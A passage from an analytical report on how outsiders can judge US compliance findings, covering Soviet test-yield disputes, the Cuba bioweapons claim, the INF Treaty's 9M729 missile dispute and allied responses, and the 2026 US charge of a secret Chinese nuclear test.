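Of the two charges in that sentence, the one with more published evidence proved less accurate. Publication allowed outsiders to find the weaknesses in that evidence within a few years, so disclosure is not a bad sign. If the weapons programme alleged in the other charge had not existed, outsiders would have had no comparable way to find out.

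### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify it until 1990, but both said that they were observing it from 1976. The 1984 report found that "a number of tests" by the Soviet Union were a likely violation. It gave no dates, yields or count, and acknowledged that the evidence was ambiguous. McClure went further in his list, claiming over 15 tests above the limit, some of them above 300 kilotons.

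The dispute was about how to convert a seismic signal into a yield. Seismologists average the magnitude recorded at many stations, then apply a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. The United States had fitted its formula to its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy. The old, cold rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits the waves well, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put the difference between the sites at about 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. Evernden and Marsh (1987) described the same bias in *Physics Today*.

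A small error in magnitude makes a large error in yield. For the Kazakh site, seismologists later settled on this relation:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton explosion at the Kazakh site has a magnitude of about 6.08. If the difference between the sites is 0.4 units, the same explosion in Nevada would register 5.68. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula, magnitude = 4.05 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield), to the Kazakh signal gets a yield of about 510 kilotons. In general, an uncorrected difference of *d* units multiplies the estimate by 10 to the power *d*/0.75.

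| Uncorrected difference | Estimate multiplied by | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | about 380 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | about 510 kilotons |

These figures are illustrations, because the constants that the US government used were classified. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.75, the last figure would be about 420 kilotons. But the effect was real, and American officials had encountered it before. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device, Longshot, on an Alaskan island above similarly cold rock. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a history of the dispute, reports that the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. With a slope of 0.75, that error equals a difference of 0.43 units.

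The government did correct its estimates, but by too little. When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring network began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the network's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting. They chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure they did not underestimate Soviet tests. That left an error of 0.15 to 0.2 units, enough to make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of 240 to 280 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the accusations that followed.

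The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* gives the opposite account, saying that the Carter administration adopted the correction to avoid confronting Moscow and so made tests of around 300 kilotons legal. That motive is hard to rule out, but the Longshot test had revealed the effect it corrects for nine years before the treaty was signed, so nobody invented the effect to excuse Soviet tests. Heritage adds that within a year new Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the limit by roughly a factor of two. If the correction were half the proper size, tests at exactly 150 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit by nearly that much.

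Even with the right correction, some legal tests will seem too large, because every measurement has random error. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About as many American tests had estimates above it by the same methods. In one set of independent estimates, a Soviet test of December 1981 measured 176 kilotons based on the fast waves that pass through the Earth's interior, and 161 when surface waves were averaged in. All the estimates were within the scatter expected from tests at or below the limit. The agency reported that statistical studies had found that the Soviets were observing a limit "consistent with compliance".

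The administration stood by its finding. Officials put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of two, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been anywhere from 75 to 300. Defense Department witnesses presented the upper part of this range as an opportunity to cheat. But a government planning to cheat could not control the direction of the error. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below, and an equal chance of measuring 600 or more.

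In June 1988, a month after the congressional study appeared, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained the finding to a House committee, treating the lack of proof that Moscow was complying as evidence that it was not. He said the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating".

Joint experiments settled the matter in practice. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites with on-site instruments, which gave them a known yield for checking the seismic formulas. For the Nevada test, the American method, which uses a cable that the shock wave crushes, reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while Soviet seismologists got 140. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, and it probably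 was, since random error could explain the excess. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling the Soviet violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

The sources for this history are not fully independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan to show that monitoring could work. The best support for their conclusion therefore comes from Ford, a severe critic of Moscow. He writes that the joint experiments put the concern to rest and demonstrated that the Soviets had not been cheating. That is a little too strong, because calibration cannot rule out that any single past test slightly exceeded the limit, but the calibration does remove most of the basis for the original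 charge.

In this case, unusually, scientists in other countries could make their own estimates without American help, because seismic waves cross borders. But Washington refused to release yield data that Moscow had supplied for past tests, although a Soviet official reportedly said that his government had no objection. The Senate Intelligence Committee also published only the key findings of its 1990 review of Soviet compliance, a classified report of more than 100 pages.

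### Cuba

In a later case, the United States revised its judgment because its own standards had changed, without new facts from outside. In May 2002 John Bolton, then under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States believed Cuba had at least a limited offensive biological warfare research effort. He offered little public evidence beyond Cuba's advanced biotechnology industry and its dealings with countries hostile to the United States. By the 2005 edition of the compliance report, the intelligence agencies considered it unclear whether Cuba had such an effort or had ever had one. They had re-examined the case under stricter rules, adopted after the prewar claims about Iraq's weapons were discredited.

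The change does not prove that Bolton was wrong, but a statement he had made with some confidence could not meet the government's own standard three years later. Cuba could not force that review, and other governments could not have known in 2002 how low the earlier standard was.

### Ford's review of 35 years

Ford offers the broadest official look back at the findings on Moscow. In his account, Soviet and Russian conduct followed the state of relations with Washington. The early reports describe widespread cheating during the tense 1980s, those around 1990 describe improvement, and those since the mid-2000s describe a return to violations across a range of agreements. Ford concludes that Moscow treats its obligations as optional when it feels it is in an adversarial relationship, which is when arms control matters most.

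Ford uses the reports as a record of what Moscow did and does not set out to test them. The same pattern would appear if American officials judged Soviet conduct more harshly whenever relations were bad, and the findings alone don't show which explanation is right. Some of his examples count against this more cynical explanation. The reports consistently found Russia in compliance with the treaties on strategic nuclear arms, even in April 2020, when relations were poor and the administration was about five weeks from announcing its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. Officials who simply wanted to discredit Russia would hardly have reported that it was complying.

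Ford also records several findings that became milder. In 2003 officials judged that Russian organisations had supplied missile technology contrary to Russia's commitments. By 2005 they wrote that the transfers were "not directly precluded" by those commitments, and in 2010 that the available information did not suggest Russia had broken them. On chemical weapons, the 2003 and 2005 editions called Russia's declarations incomplete and found a violation, but the 2010 edition said only that the United States could not tell whether they were complete. The findings became harsher again after the nerve agent attack in Britain in 2018.

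In one of the more creditable entries, from January 1993, officials noted published allegations that Moscow had developed a new type of nerve agent, and wrote that they lacked the information to assess them. Such agents later became widely known as novichoks, and the United States found that Russia had used one in the 2018 attack. The officials had given other governments an accurate warning without claiming more than they knew.

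### Why there is no honest accuracy rate

Counting the four Soviet cases as two right and two wrong does not give a meaningful rate of reliability, partly because most cases never reach a verdict. In 1986 Reagan ended American observance of the two SALT agreements, citing Soviet violations, and his 1987 report left SALT out of its detailed findings. One of the open cases concerned the SS-16, a missile that Moscow had promised not to deploy. Officials had called its deployment a "probable violation" in 1984 and still thought it probable in 1987, but the question lost its legal importance before outsiders could learn the answer.

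The published cases are also a selection, since the public version left out whatever American diplomats had not yet raised with Moscow. In December 1985 it omitted "two sensitive issues", according to the White House. Even the classified report could leave out the most sensitive intelligence, which officials might brief to Congress separately. Outsiders cannot tell whether, on balance, these omissions make the public record look better or worse than the full one. Holding back cases because the intelligence is especially good would make it look worse, while holding back weak cases to avoid embarrassment would make it look better.

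The reports also provide no natural unit to count. A single Soviet missile, the SS-25, led to separate findings in 1985 on whether it was a forbidden new type, its warhead weight, the coding of its test signals and the concealment of its launcher. Estimates of the total number of violations also varied widely. The January 1984 report covered seven issues, while McClure claimed more than 40 violations. An advisory committee found that Moscow had breached half of 26 agreements, and Reagan passed its work to Congress without formally endorsing it, as Time reported. An accuracy rate based on any one of these lists would be a poor guide to the accuracy of the others.

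Hedged findings are also hard to judge. If officials call ten violations "likely" and three turn out not to have happened, they may still have used the word correctly. Checking this would require many resolved cases at each level of confidence, and there are only a few. In the 1984 report, the radar finding, worded "almost certainly", proved right and the finding about the tests, worded "likely", proved doubtful, so the hedges were useful in that comparison. They did not help distinguish between the two biological charges, which officials stated equally firmly.

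The reports cannot list violations that nobody has detected. The 2010 to 2013 editions recorded no new issues under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although the United States later said that Russia had begun flight-testing a banned missile in 2008. The omission is known only because the United States eventually found the missile. Counting published findings can at best reveal false alarms. It cannot show how many violations the reports missed, which is what a government would most need to know if it took the absence of a finding as a sign of compliance.

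Finally, the resolved cases are unusual. The Krasnoyarsk and biological programme cases were resolved because the Soviet Union opened up and then collapsed. Outside scientists could settle the yellow rain and test-yield disputes because they could examine leaves and seismic records for themselves. Findings that rest on secret evidence about a closed government are rarely tested in either way. In the 2025 edition, this applies more to the finding on North Korea's biological weapons than to the one on Iran's nuclear safeguards.

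## How do allies, accused states and non-aligned states respond?

Other governments usually have to respond to an American finding long before anyone can test it. The best documented example is the July 2014 finding that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft.

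Missiles of this kind mainly threatened Europe, yet no European member of NATO was a party to the treaty (Kubiak, *The INF Treaty*, 2018). The allies were therefore third states in this dispute, though unusually well-connected ones. They could ask Washington for confidential briefings, and at least one claimed to have its own intelligence.

### From a bare finding to a named missile

The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for lawmakers last updated in August 2019, traces what Washington disclosed and when. Russia reportedly began testing the missile in question in 2008 at the Kapustin Yar range in western Russia. American officials did not see a violation at first, because the treaty let both sides test naval and air-launched missiles on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. Rose Gottemoeller,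 then under secretary of state for arms control, told a House committee in 2015 that the United States learned only later in the test series that the missile was meant for ground launch. Officials reportedly mentioned their concerns to Congress in late 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013 and briefed a NATO arms control committee in January 2014, six months before the public finding.

In the 2014 compliance report, the State Department found that Russia had broken the ban on having, making or flight-testing ground-launched cruise missiles of the prohibited range, and on having or making launchers for them. The department listed the treaty's prohibitions but did not specify which of them Russia had broken. Readers could not tell which missile was at issue, when Russia had tested it, or how many there were.

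Outside experts had to guess at the details behind the US finding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written just after the finding, asked why the intelligence agencies had needed six years. It suggested that the agencies had disagreed about the missile, or that early flights had stayed under 500 kilometres and a longer one had followed in 2012 or 2013. The United States eventually said that the long flights came before the short ones. Other analysts suspected the R-500, a known cruise missile, or the RS-26, a ballistic missile. The State Department ruled out both in its 2017 compliance report.

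| When | What the United States made public | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Russia had violated the ban on ground-launched cruise missiles | 1 |
| 2015 and 2016 editions | The missile met the treaty's definition, so all missiles and launchers of its type were illegal | 1 |
| 2017 edition | The kinds of information given to Russia, and two missiles that were not at issue | 2 |
| November 2017 | The missile's Russian name, 9M729 | 3 |
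| November 2018 | The design bureau, rough dates and the two kinds of test | 3 |

In the 2017 edition, the department wrote that it had given Russia the names of the companies that made the missile, the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. It did not publish these details. The accused government therefore had much more of the American case than any third state that relied on the public text. The usual argument for secrecy, protecting sources and methods, is weaker here because Washington most needed to hide them from Russia, which already had the coordinates. With the same coordinates, outsiders could have searched old commercial satellite images for launchers.

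Christopher Ford, then at the National Security Council, identified the missile as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Until then Russia had not acknowledged that the missile existed. Afterwards it accepted that the missile was real and disputed only its range, so outsiders knew what the two governments disagreed about.

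A year later, Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats explained the charge in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said that the Novator design bureau developed the missile and that Russia had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015. According to Coats, Russia first flew it "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could have been legal by itself, the long flight for a naval missile and the short flight for a ground-launched missile that could go no further. But once a missile has flown the longer distance, putting it on a road-mobile launcher breaks the treaty, as The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) explains.

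The argument works only if Russia fired the same missile from both launchers. Coats said that it did, but he published no image, flight data or measurement that would let anyone check, so his account stays at level 3. The four years of silence also seem to have protected little, because specialists outside government had discussed a very similar explanation since 2014 and Gottemoeller's 2015 testimony suggested the same one.

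### How the allies came to agree

NATO adopted the American finding slowly. At their summit in September 2014, allied leaders called on Russia to ensure "full and verifiable compliance" but did not say it had broken the treaty. In December 2017 the allies said they had identified a Russian missile system that raised serious concerns. In October 2018 the alliance's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called a violation "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December 2018 the foreign ministers finally declared, in a NATO statement, that the allies "have concluded" that the 9M729 missile violated the treaty.

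According to Kubiak, some European governments at first found the American evidence "not compelling enough", and Washington needed more than three years to persuade its allies. She does not name these governments. She also gives other reasons for their hesitation: the allies were not parties to the treaty, they were already within range of other Russian missiles, and they disagreed about how to deal with Moscow. Their hesitation is therefore an imperfect measure of how good the evidence was.

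The allies may have seen little of the American intelligence. BASIC, a nuclear policy research group, wrote, apparently in 2017, that the United States had not yet shared it with them. That seems to contradict reports of a NATO briefing in January 2014, unless American officials presented their conclusion there but withheld the intelligence behind it. By late 2017, the US defence secretary, James Mattis, had shared intelligence, including satellite imagery, at a secret meeting of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, according to a Der Spiegel report relayed by Arkin (2017) in *Russia Violated INF Treaty, Deployed Nuclear-Capable Missiles*.

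Germany is the best documented of the cautious allies. ECFR's *Russia, Germany, and the INF* criticised Berlin for staying out of the debate after 2014. Members of the Left Party in the German parliament later asked what the government knew about the missile. The government replied on 1 March 2018 in *Vorwürfe der Nichteinhaltung des INF-Vertrags für nukleare Mittelstreckensysteme*. It summarised the American compliance reports and said it shared NATO's "concern", which was weaker than agreeing that Russia had broken the treaty. It refused to describe its own intelligence, even in a classified answer to parliament, because doing so might damage cooperation with foreign services. Although the missile could reach Germany, German legislators learned little more from the reply than they could have read in the American reports.

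Germany's position then hardened. On 20 November 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel said "we know" that Russia had not been complying with the treaty for some time, as Kuehn, a German arms control researcher, recalled in a written statement to the Bundestag. About a week later, German intelligence services reportedly judged the American evidence convincing.

In *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), a letter to parliament dated 27 November, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers wrote that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" that Russia had developed the 9M729, was now introducing it, and had given it a range of more than 500 kilometres. The ministers attributed their conclusion to intelligence but published none of it. NL Times reported the letter under a headline that overstated it, *Netherlands has proof Russia developed prohibited cruise missile* (2018).

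The joint declaration a week later was partly the result of a bargain, so outsiders would have been wrong to read it as 29 separate assessments of the evidence. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty. At the December meeting, allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). Pompeo gave Russia 60 days, and "in turn" the ministers agreed to declare Russia in material breach.

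### Loyalty, briefings and independent evidence

A government can endorse another government's finding out of loyalty, because a confidential briefing has convinced it, or because it has its own evidence. The public statements often look alike, but some are much more useful to a third state than others.

Allies acting out of loyalty would have endorsed the finding whether or not it was right. Kubiak describes how much the European allies valued a display of unity towards Russia, and NATO's procedures hide any differences between them. When German legislators asked which allies had "identified" the missile system, their government replied only that the North Atlantic Council decides by consensus. The clearest case of loyalty may be a less noticed line in the declaration of December 2018, which said that the United States had "remained in full compliance" with the treaty since it entered into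 force. The allies had pressed Moscow for years to explain its missile, but Kubiak writes that they did not press Washington on its own compliance.

Germany's later position looks more like agreement after a briefing than independent confirmation. It carries some weight, because Germany badly wanted to keep the treaty and had reason to resist a finding that helped the United States leave it. But German officials were still relying on intelligence selected by the United States. If American analysts had wrongly concluded that the missile on the fixed launcher and the one on the mobile launcher were the same, their German colleagues would probably have repeated the mistake. Germany's agreement therefore suggests that the undisclosed evidence is persuasive, but it gives other third states no new information about the missile.

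Only independent evidence can do that, which makes the Dutch letter the most valuable allied response in the case. Its value depends on what "independently" means. The letter is corroboration if Dutch analysts collected their own intelligence, but closer to a second opinion if they made their own analysis of material from the United States. The text fits both readings. The timing also leaves room for doubt. Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* reported that, on the day of the letter, Coats announced he was going to Brussels to explain the American decision to withdraw. But the Dutch ministers also promised in the letter to keep working to save the treaty, and confirming the violation made that harder, so they seem to have had little political reason to exaggerate.

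The Dutch ministers could have helped other governments more, without giving up much, by saying whether they had collected any of the underlying data themselves. Outsiders would then have known whether there were two sources or one. When NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) repeated the finding in February, no more governments were behind it and no new evidence had been published.

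### Russia's reply

Coats said that for five years Russia routinely denied any wrongdoing, asked for more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile, and accused the United States of violations in return. He was not neutral, but most of what is public fits his description. In 2013 Russian officials said that they had investigated the matter and considered the case closed. After a meeting in September 2014 they complained that the Americans had offered no details, which was a fair criticism of the published finding.

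Some of the denials were hard to believe. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that in February 2017, after press reports that Russia had deployed the missile, the Kremlin's spokesman said nobody had formally notified Russia of any compliance problem. Yet three months earlier in Geneva, Russian diplomats had attended a meeting that the United States had called about this problem at the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. According to the same article, independent Russian experts were also sceptical of the latest American claims.

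After Washington named the missile, Russia gave a more specific defence. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said in November 2018 that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the Iskander-M system. He said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. He also denied that Russia had shortened the flights by only partly filling the tank, saying that the fuel system's design ruled this out.

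Even an accurate account of that flight could not have settled the matter. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. A cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early, so the distance covered in one test is only a lower bound on its range. To estimate the maximum, analysts also need its weight and fuel capacity.

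On 23 January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés and journalists. Russian officials said that the missile was slightly longer than its predecessor, the 9M728, because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not increase its range. No American or NATO officials came. They called the event a public relations exercise and objected that a static display gave no information about the missile's range.

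The objection is mostly right. A visitor could have measured the canister and worked out an upper limit on the fuel inside, but not the actual amount. Russia also had little reason to reveal more at the display because, as Kubiak notes, a credible demonstration with an unfavourable result would have obliged it to destroy the missiles. Still, the attachés who attended could not compare the canister with the American evidence, and the Americans who had that evidence did not attend.

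The two governments' main dispute was over the earlier flights from the fixed launcher. Russia said these had involved a different missile. Coats said Moscow refused to answer questions about them, despite the detail Washington had supplied. In its 2019 compliance report, the State Department listed the "lack of an explanation for these tests" and Russia's general secrecy as "important context", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. Secrecy is weak evidence of a violation because Russia also hides legal weapons. Its refusal to discuss particular flights is stronger evidence, because an innocent explanation was available and Russia could have given it in confidence.

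### The countercharges

Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty through the missiles it used as targets in missile defence tests, its armed drones, and the launchers at its missile defence site in Romania, with another site planned in Poland.

The complaint about target missiles was the weakest. Some of the targets used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles, and one type, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres, well inside the banned range. But the treaty covered only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and the targets never carried warheads. The treaty also expressly allowed older booster stages to be used for research. The Congressional Research Service agreed with the Pentagon on this point.

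Armed drones raise a more serious compliance question than Washington admitted. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a drone fits that description fairly well. The Pentagon answered that the treaty did not restrict drones because they are reusable aircraft that return after releasing their weapons. The Congressional Research Service agreed, adding that drones have pilots on the ground and do not leave a launcher behind. These distinctions are sensible, but the definition as quoted does not depend on whether the vehicle returns, so the American case rests more on the treaty's purpose than on its wording.

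Independent experts took the complaint about the launchers most seriously. The site in Romania, which became operational in May 2016, fires its interceptors from the Mk-41, a launcher that the US Navy also uses at sea to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Moscow argued that the treaty banned any launcher able to fire a Tomahawk from land. The State Department replied that the land version shares some structural parts with the naval one but lacks the software, fire control hardware and other equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk.

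The Congressional Research Service thought that the law favoured the United States, because a launcher counted under the treaty if it launched ground-launched cruise missiles, and nobody had tested the Mk-41 with one. But the analysts called the treaty's definitions "somewhat circular" and thought that Russia's complaint had some logic to it. They also noted that the INF Treaty, unlike earlier agreements, did not require similar systems with different purposes to have visible differences related to their capabilities, and that software is not visible from outside. They suggested that Washington might take extra steps to reassure Moscow even if the law did not require them.

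Kubiak considered a banned missile more serious than a suspect launcher but called both "legitimate concerns". She criticised the United States for asking Russia to prove its compliance without offering to demonstrate its own. She favoured mutual inspections, which former senior officials on both sides also supported. According to press reports, Russia made a similar proposal in Geneva on 15 January 2019, offering to show the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

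The refusal made sense if the American finding was correct, because Russia would have been exchanging inspection of an illegal missile for inspection of a legal launcher. The refusal also meant that nobody outside the American government tested the claim about the software. In its answer of March 2018, Germany dismissed the Russian complaint by citing the treaty's exemption for interceptors and the State Department's own description of the launchers, so it was passing on an ally's assurance. The United States and Russia both suspended their obligations in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August with both sets of accusations unresolved.

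### The usual replies to the annual report

Russia treats the yearly compliance report in much the same way. Its foreign ministry commented on the 2014 edition on 1 August, within days of its release, and included the complaint about the launchers. In April 2018 the ministry responded to the American assessment with an "assessment" of its own. Russia calls the charges groundless, says it keeps its agreements, and sets out what it regards as American violations. The State Department also publishes rebuttals, and in one it refers to "baseless Russian allegations".

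China's foreign ministry usually rejects the findings, describes China as a responsible party to its treaties, and points to American conduct such as the withdrawal from the INF Treaty and resistance to a verification system for biological weapons. Many of these points are true and easy to check, but a state breaks no obligation by leaving a treaty under its withdrawal clause or refusing to negotiate a new one. American conduct is also little evidence of whether China has kept its own commitments.

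A third state's foreign ministry can use a counter-list to identify compliance issues without relying on its conclusions. Russia's lists, for example, include some questions about American compliance that the State Department leaves out of its public text, and the one about the Mk-41 was reasonable.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objects to national compliance reports in principle. It holds that the bodies created by a treaty should judge compliance with it, rather than individual states. On nuclear safeguards, for example, it regards the International Atomic Energy Agency as the only competent authority. This position directly benefits members such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, which have all appeared in the American reports. It also suits members such as Indonesia, which have no great stake in those cases and no means of checking American intelligence.

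The principle of leaving compliance judgments to a treaty's own body works where a strong inspectorate exists, but in the INF dispute it would have given non-aligned governments no ruling on the 9M729 missile before the treaty ended. On-site inspections had ended in May 2001, and the Special Verification Commission was a meeting of the parties, without independent inspectors or judges. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part when it met in November 2016, for the first time in more than a decade. The German government noted that the parties had agreed to keep the details of their talks confidential.

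The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so governments that would rather not depend on American findings about biological weapons have no inspectors to ask. The Non-Aligned Movement has long called for a binding verification agreement to fill this gap, but the United States rejected a draft of one in 2001.

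## What could outsiders check when the United States accused China of a nuclear test?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has its own monitoring network, unlike the ban on biological weapons. The CTBTO in Vienna, which is preparing for the treaty's entry into force, already runs about 300 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities. When the United States accused China in February 2026 of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, outsiders could therefore compare the charge with measurements that neither government had made.

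The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, including China and the United States. Both have signed it, though, and say they observe a voluntary moratorium on testing. The United States applies a "zero-yield" standard, which forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small, but allows experiments that stop short of one. Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, recalls in *The CTBT at 30* that China's chief negotiator also said in 1996 that the ban would apply "without any threshold". Since the accusation, China has not claimed that small tests are allowed, so the dispute is about what happened.

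### From concern to accusation

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that China was using "explosive containment chambers" at its nuclear test site (Ford 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). The site, Lop Nur, is in the western region of Xinjiang. In its August 2019 compliance report, the State Department wrote that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to the Arms Control Association. The words "or experiments" left open the possibility that the work was legal, and the department did not find that China had broken a commitment.

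The department was more specific in the 2020 edition. It mentioned the containment chambers, extensive digging, possible preparations to use Lop Nur year-round, and frequent interruptions in the data from CTBTO stations in China. It said these raised concerns about China's adherence to the zero-yield standard. Outsiders could look for the digging in satellite images, and the CTBTO could tell when data stopped arriving. But a state would also need tunnels for legal experiments. Rombach, a researcher at the German institute SWP, notes in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites.

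Ford, the former official who reviewed the reports on Moscow, helped prepare the 2020 edition. He writes that its sentences on Lop Nur "were all we had permission to say about China at the time", and that the text referred readers to a classified annex for more.

In April 2025 the State Department wrote that it had identified "no new adherence issues" with the testing moratoria, but said that this applied only to the unclassified report. It remained concerned about China and Russia because of their secrecy and the issues it had raised before.

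The accusation came ten months later, on 6 February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum of about 65 states in Geneva. DiNanno (2026), whose speech is annexed to the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used a technique called decoupling to hide them from seismic monitors. The Arms Control Association calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

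The accusation came more than five and a half years after the alleged test. If it is true, any government that took the lack of a public finding as a sign of China's good conduct was wrong throughout that time. But the 2025 wording does not prove that officials were withholding a finding, because that edition mainly covered events in 2024 and a test in 2020 would not have been new. TWZ, a defence news site, noted after the speech that it was unclear when American officials had reached their assessment.

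American analysts may have concluded early that China had conducted a nuclear test and kept that conclusion secret, or they may have become confident only later. The public record fits both explanations. In *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, Hansler and Atwood report that a former senior official told CNN the government had declassified information about the test. That shows the information was once secret, but not when analysts drew their conclusion from it. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), point to American experiments between 2021 and 2023 in which scientists used conventional explosives to learn how to detect hidden nuclear tests. The results might have helped analysts interpret older data.

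### A date, then a time and a station

DiNanno gave the date but no time, magnitude or exact place. He mentioned "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" when describing tests that China had prepared for, but did not make clear whether the 22 June test was one of them.

Outsiders could check little with the date alone. Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site. The databases listed a magnitude 4.1 event on the alleged test date, but it was about 200 kilometres away and ten kilometres deep, so they thought a connection was unlikely. They concluded that their images neither supported nor disproved the charge, since China could have used another part of the site or left no trace on the surface.

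On the day of the speech, the CTBTO also said that its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" and that more detailed analyses had not changed this result.

Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw supplied the missing details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 Greenwich time. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, part of the CTBTO's network and about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur. Because the United States was relying on a recording others could examine, the published evidence for the tremor rose from level 3 to level 4 on the disclosure scale.

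On the same day the CTBTO (2026) announced that its network had detected "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, published an analysis of the signal. By then specialists knew which recording to examine and which minute of it to look at.

Osugi (2026), of the Japan Institute of International Affairs, writes in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that it is unclear why the CTBTO's first statement did not mention the two events. That statement is compatible with the later one, because a tremor can be too weak to count as "consistent with" a nuclear explosion. But anyone who read only the first statement could easily have thought that the instruments had recorded nothing. Rodgers and Bermudez cited the first statement to support their own negative result.

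### What a faint signal can show

A seismic station records how the ground moves as waves pass. Compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock in the direction of travel, arrive first. Shear waves, which shake the rock from side to side, are slower. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces mainly compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Seismologists therefore compare the strength of the two types of wave to judge whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake.

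NORSAR found that the signal from Kazakhstan had strong compressional waves relative to shear waves, which an explosion can produce. It cautioned that natural earthquakes can look similar, "particularly when observations are limited to a single high-quality station". It concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation that a nuclear test took place", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that he did not see "really strong conclusive evidence" and thought a natural event was still possible (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

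The CTBTO did not determine the cause either. It said its network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but the two events were "far below that level". With this data alone, it said, "it is not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

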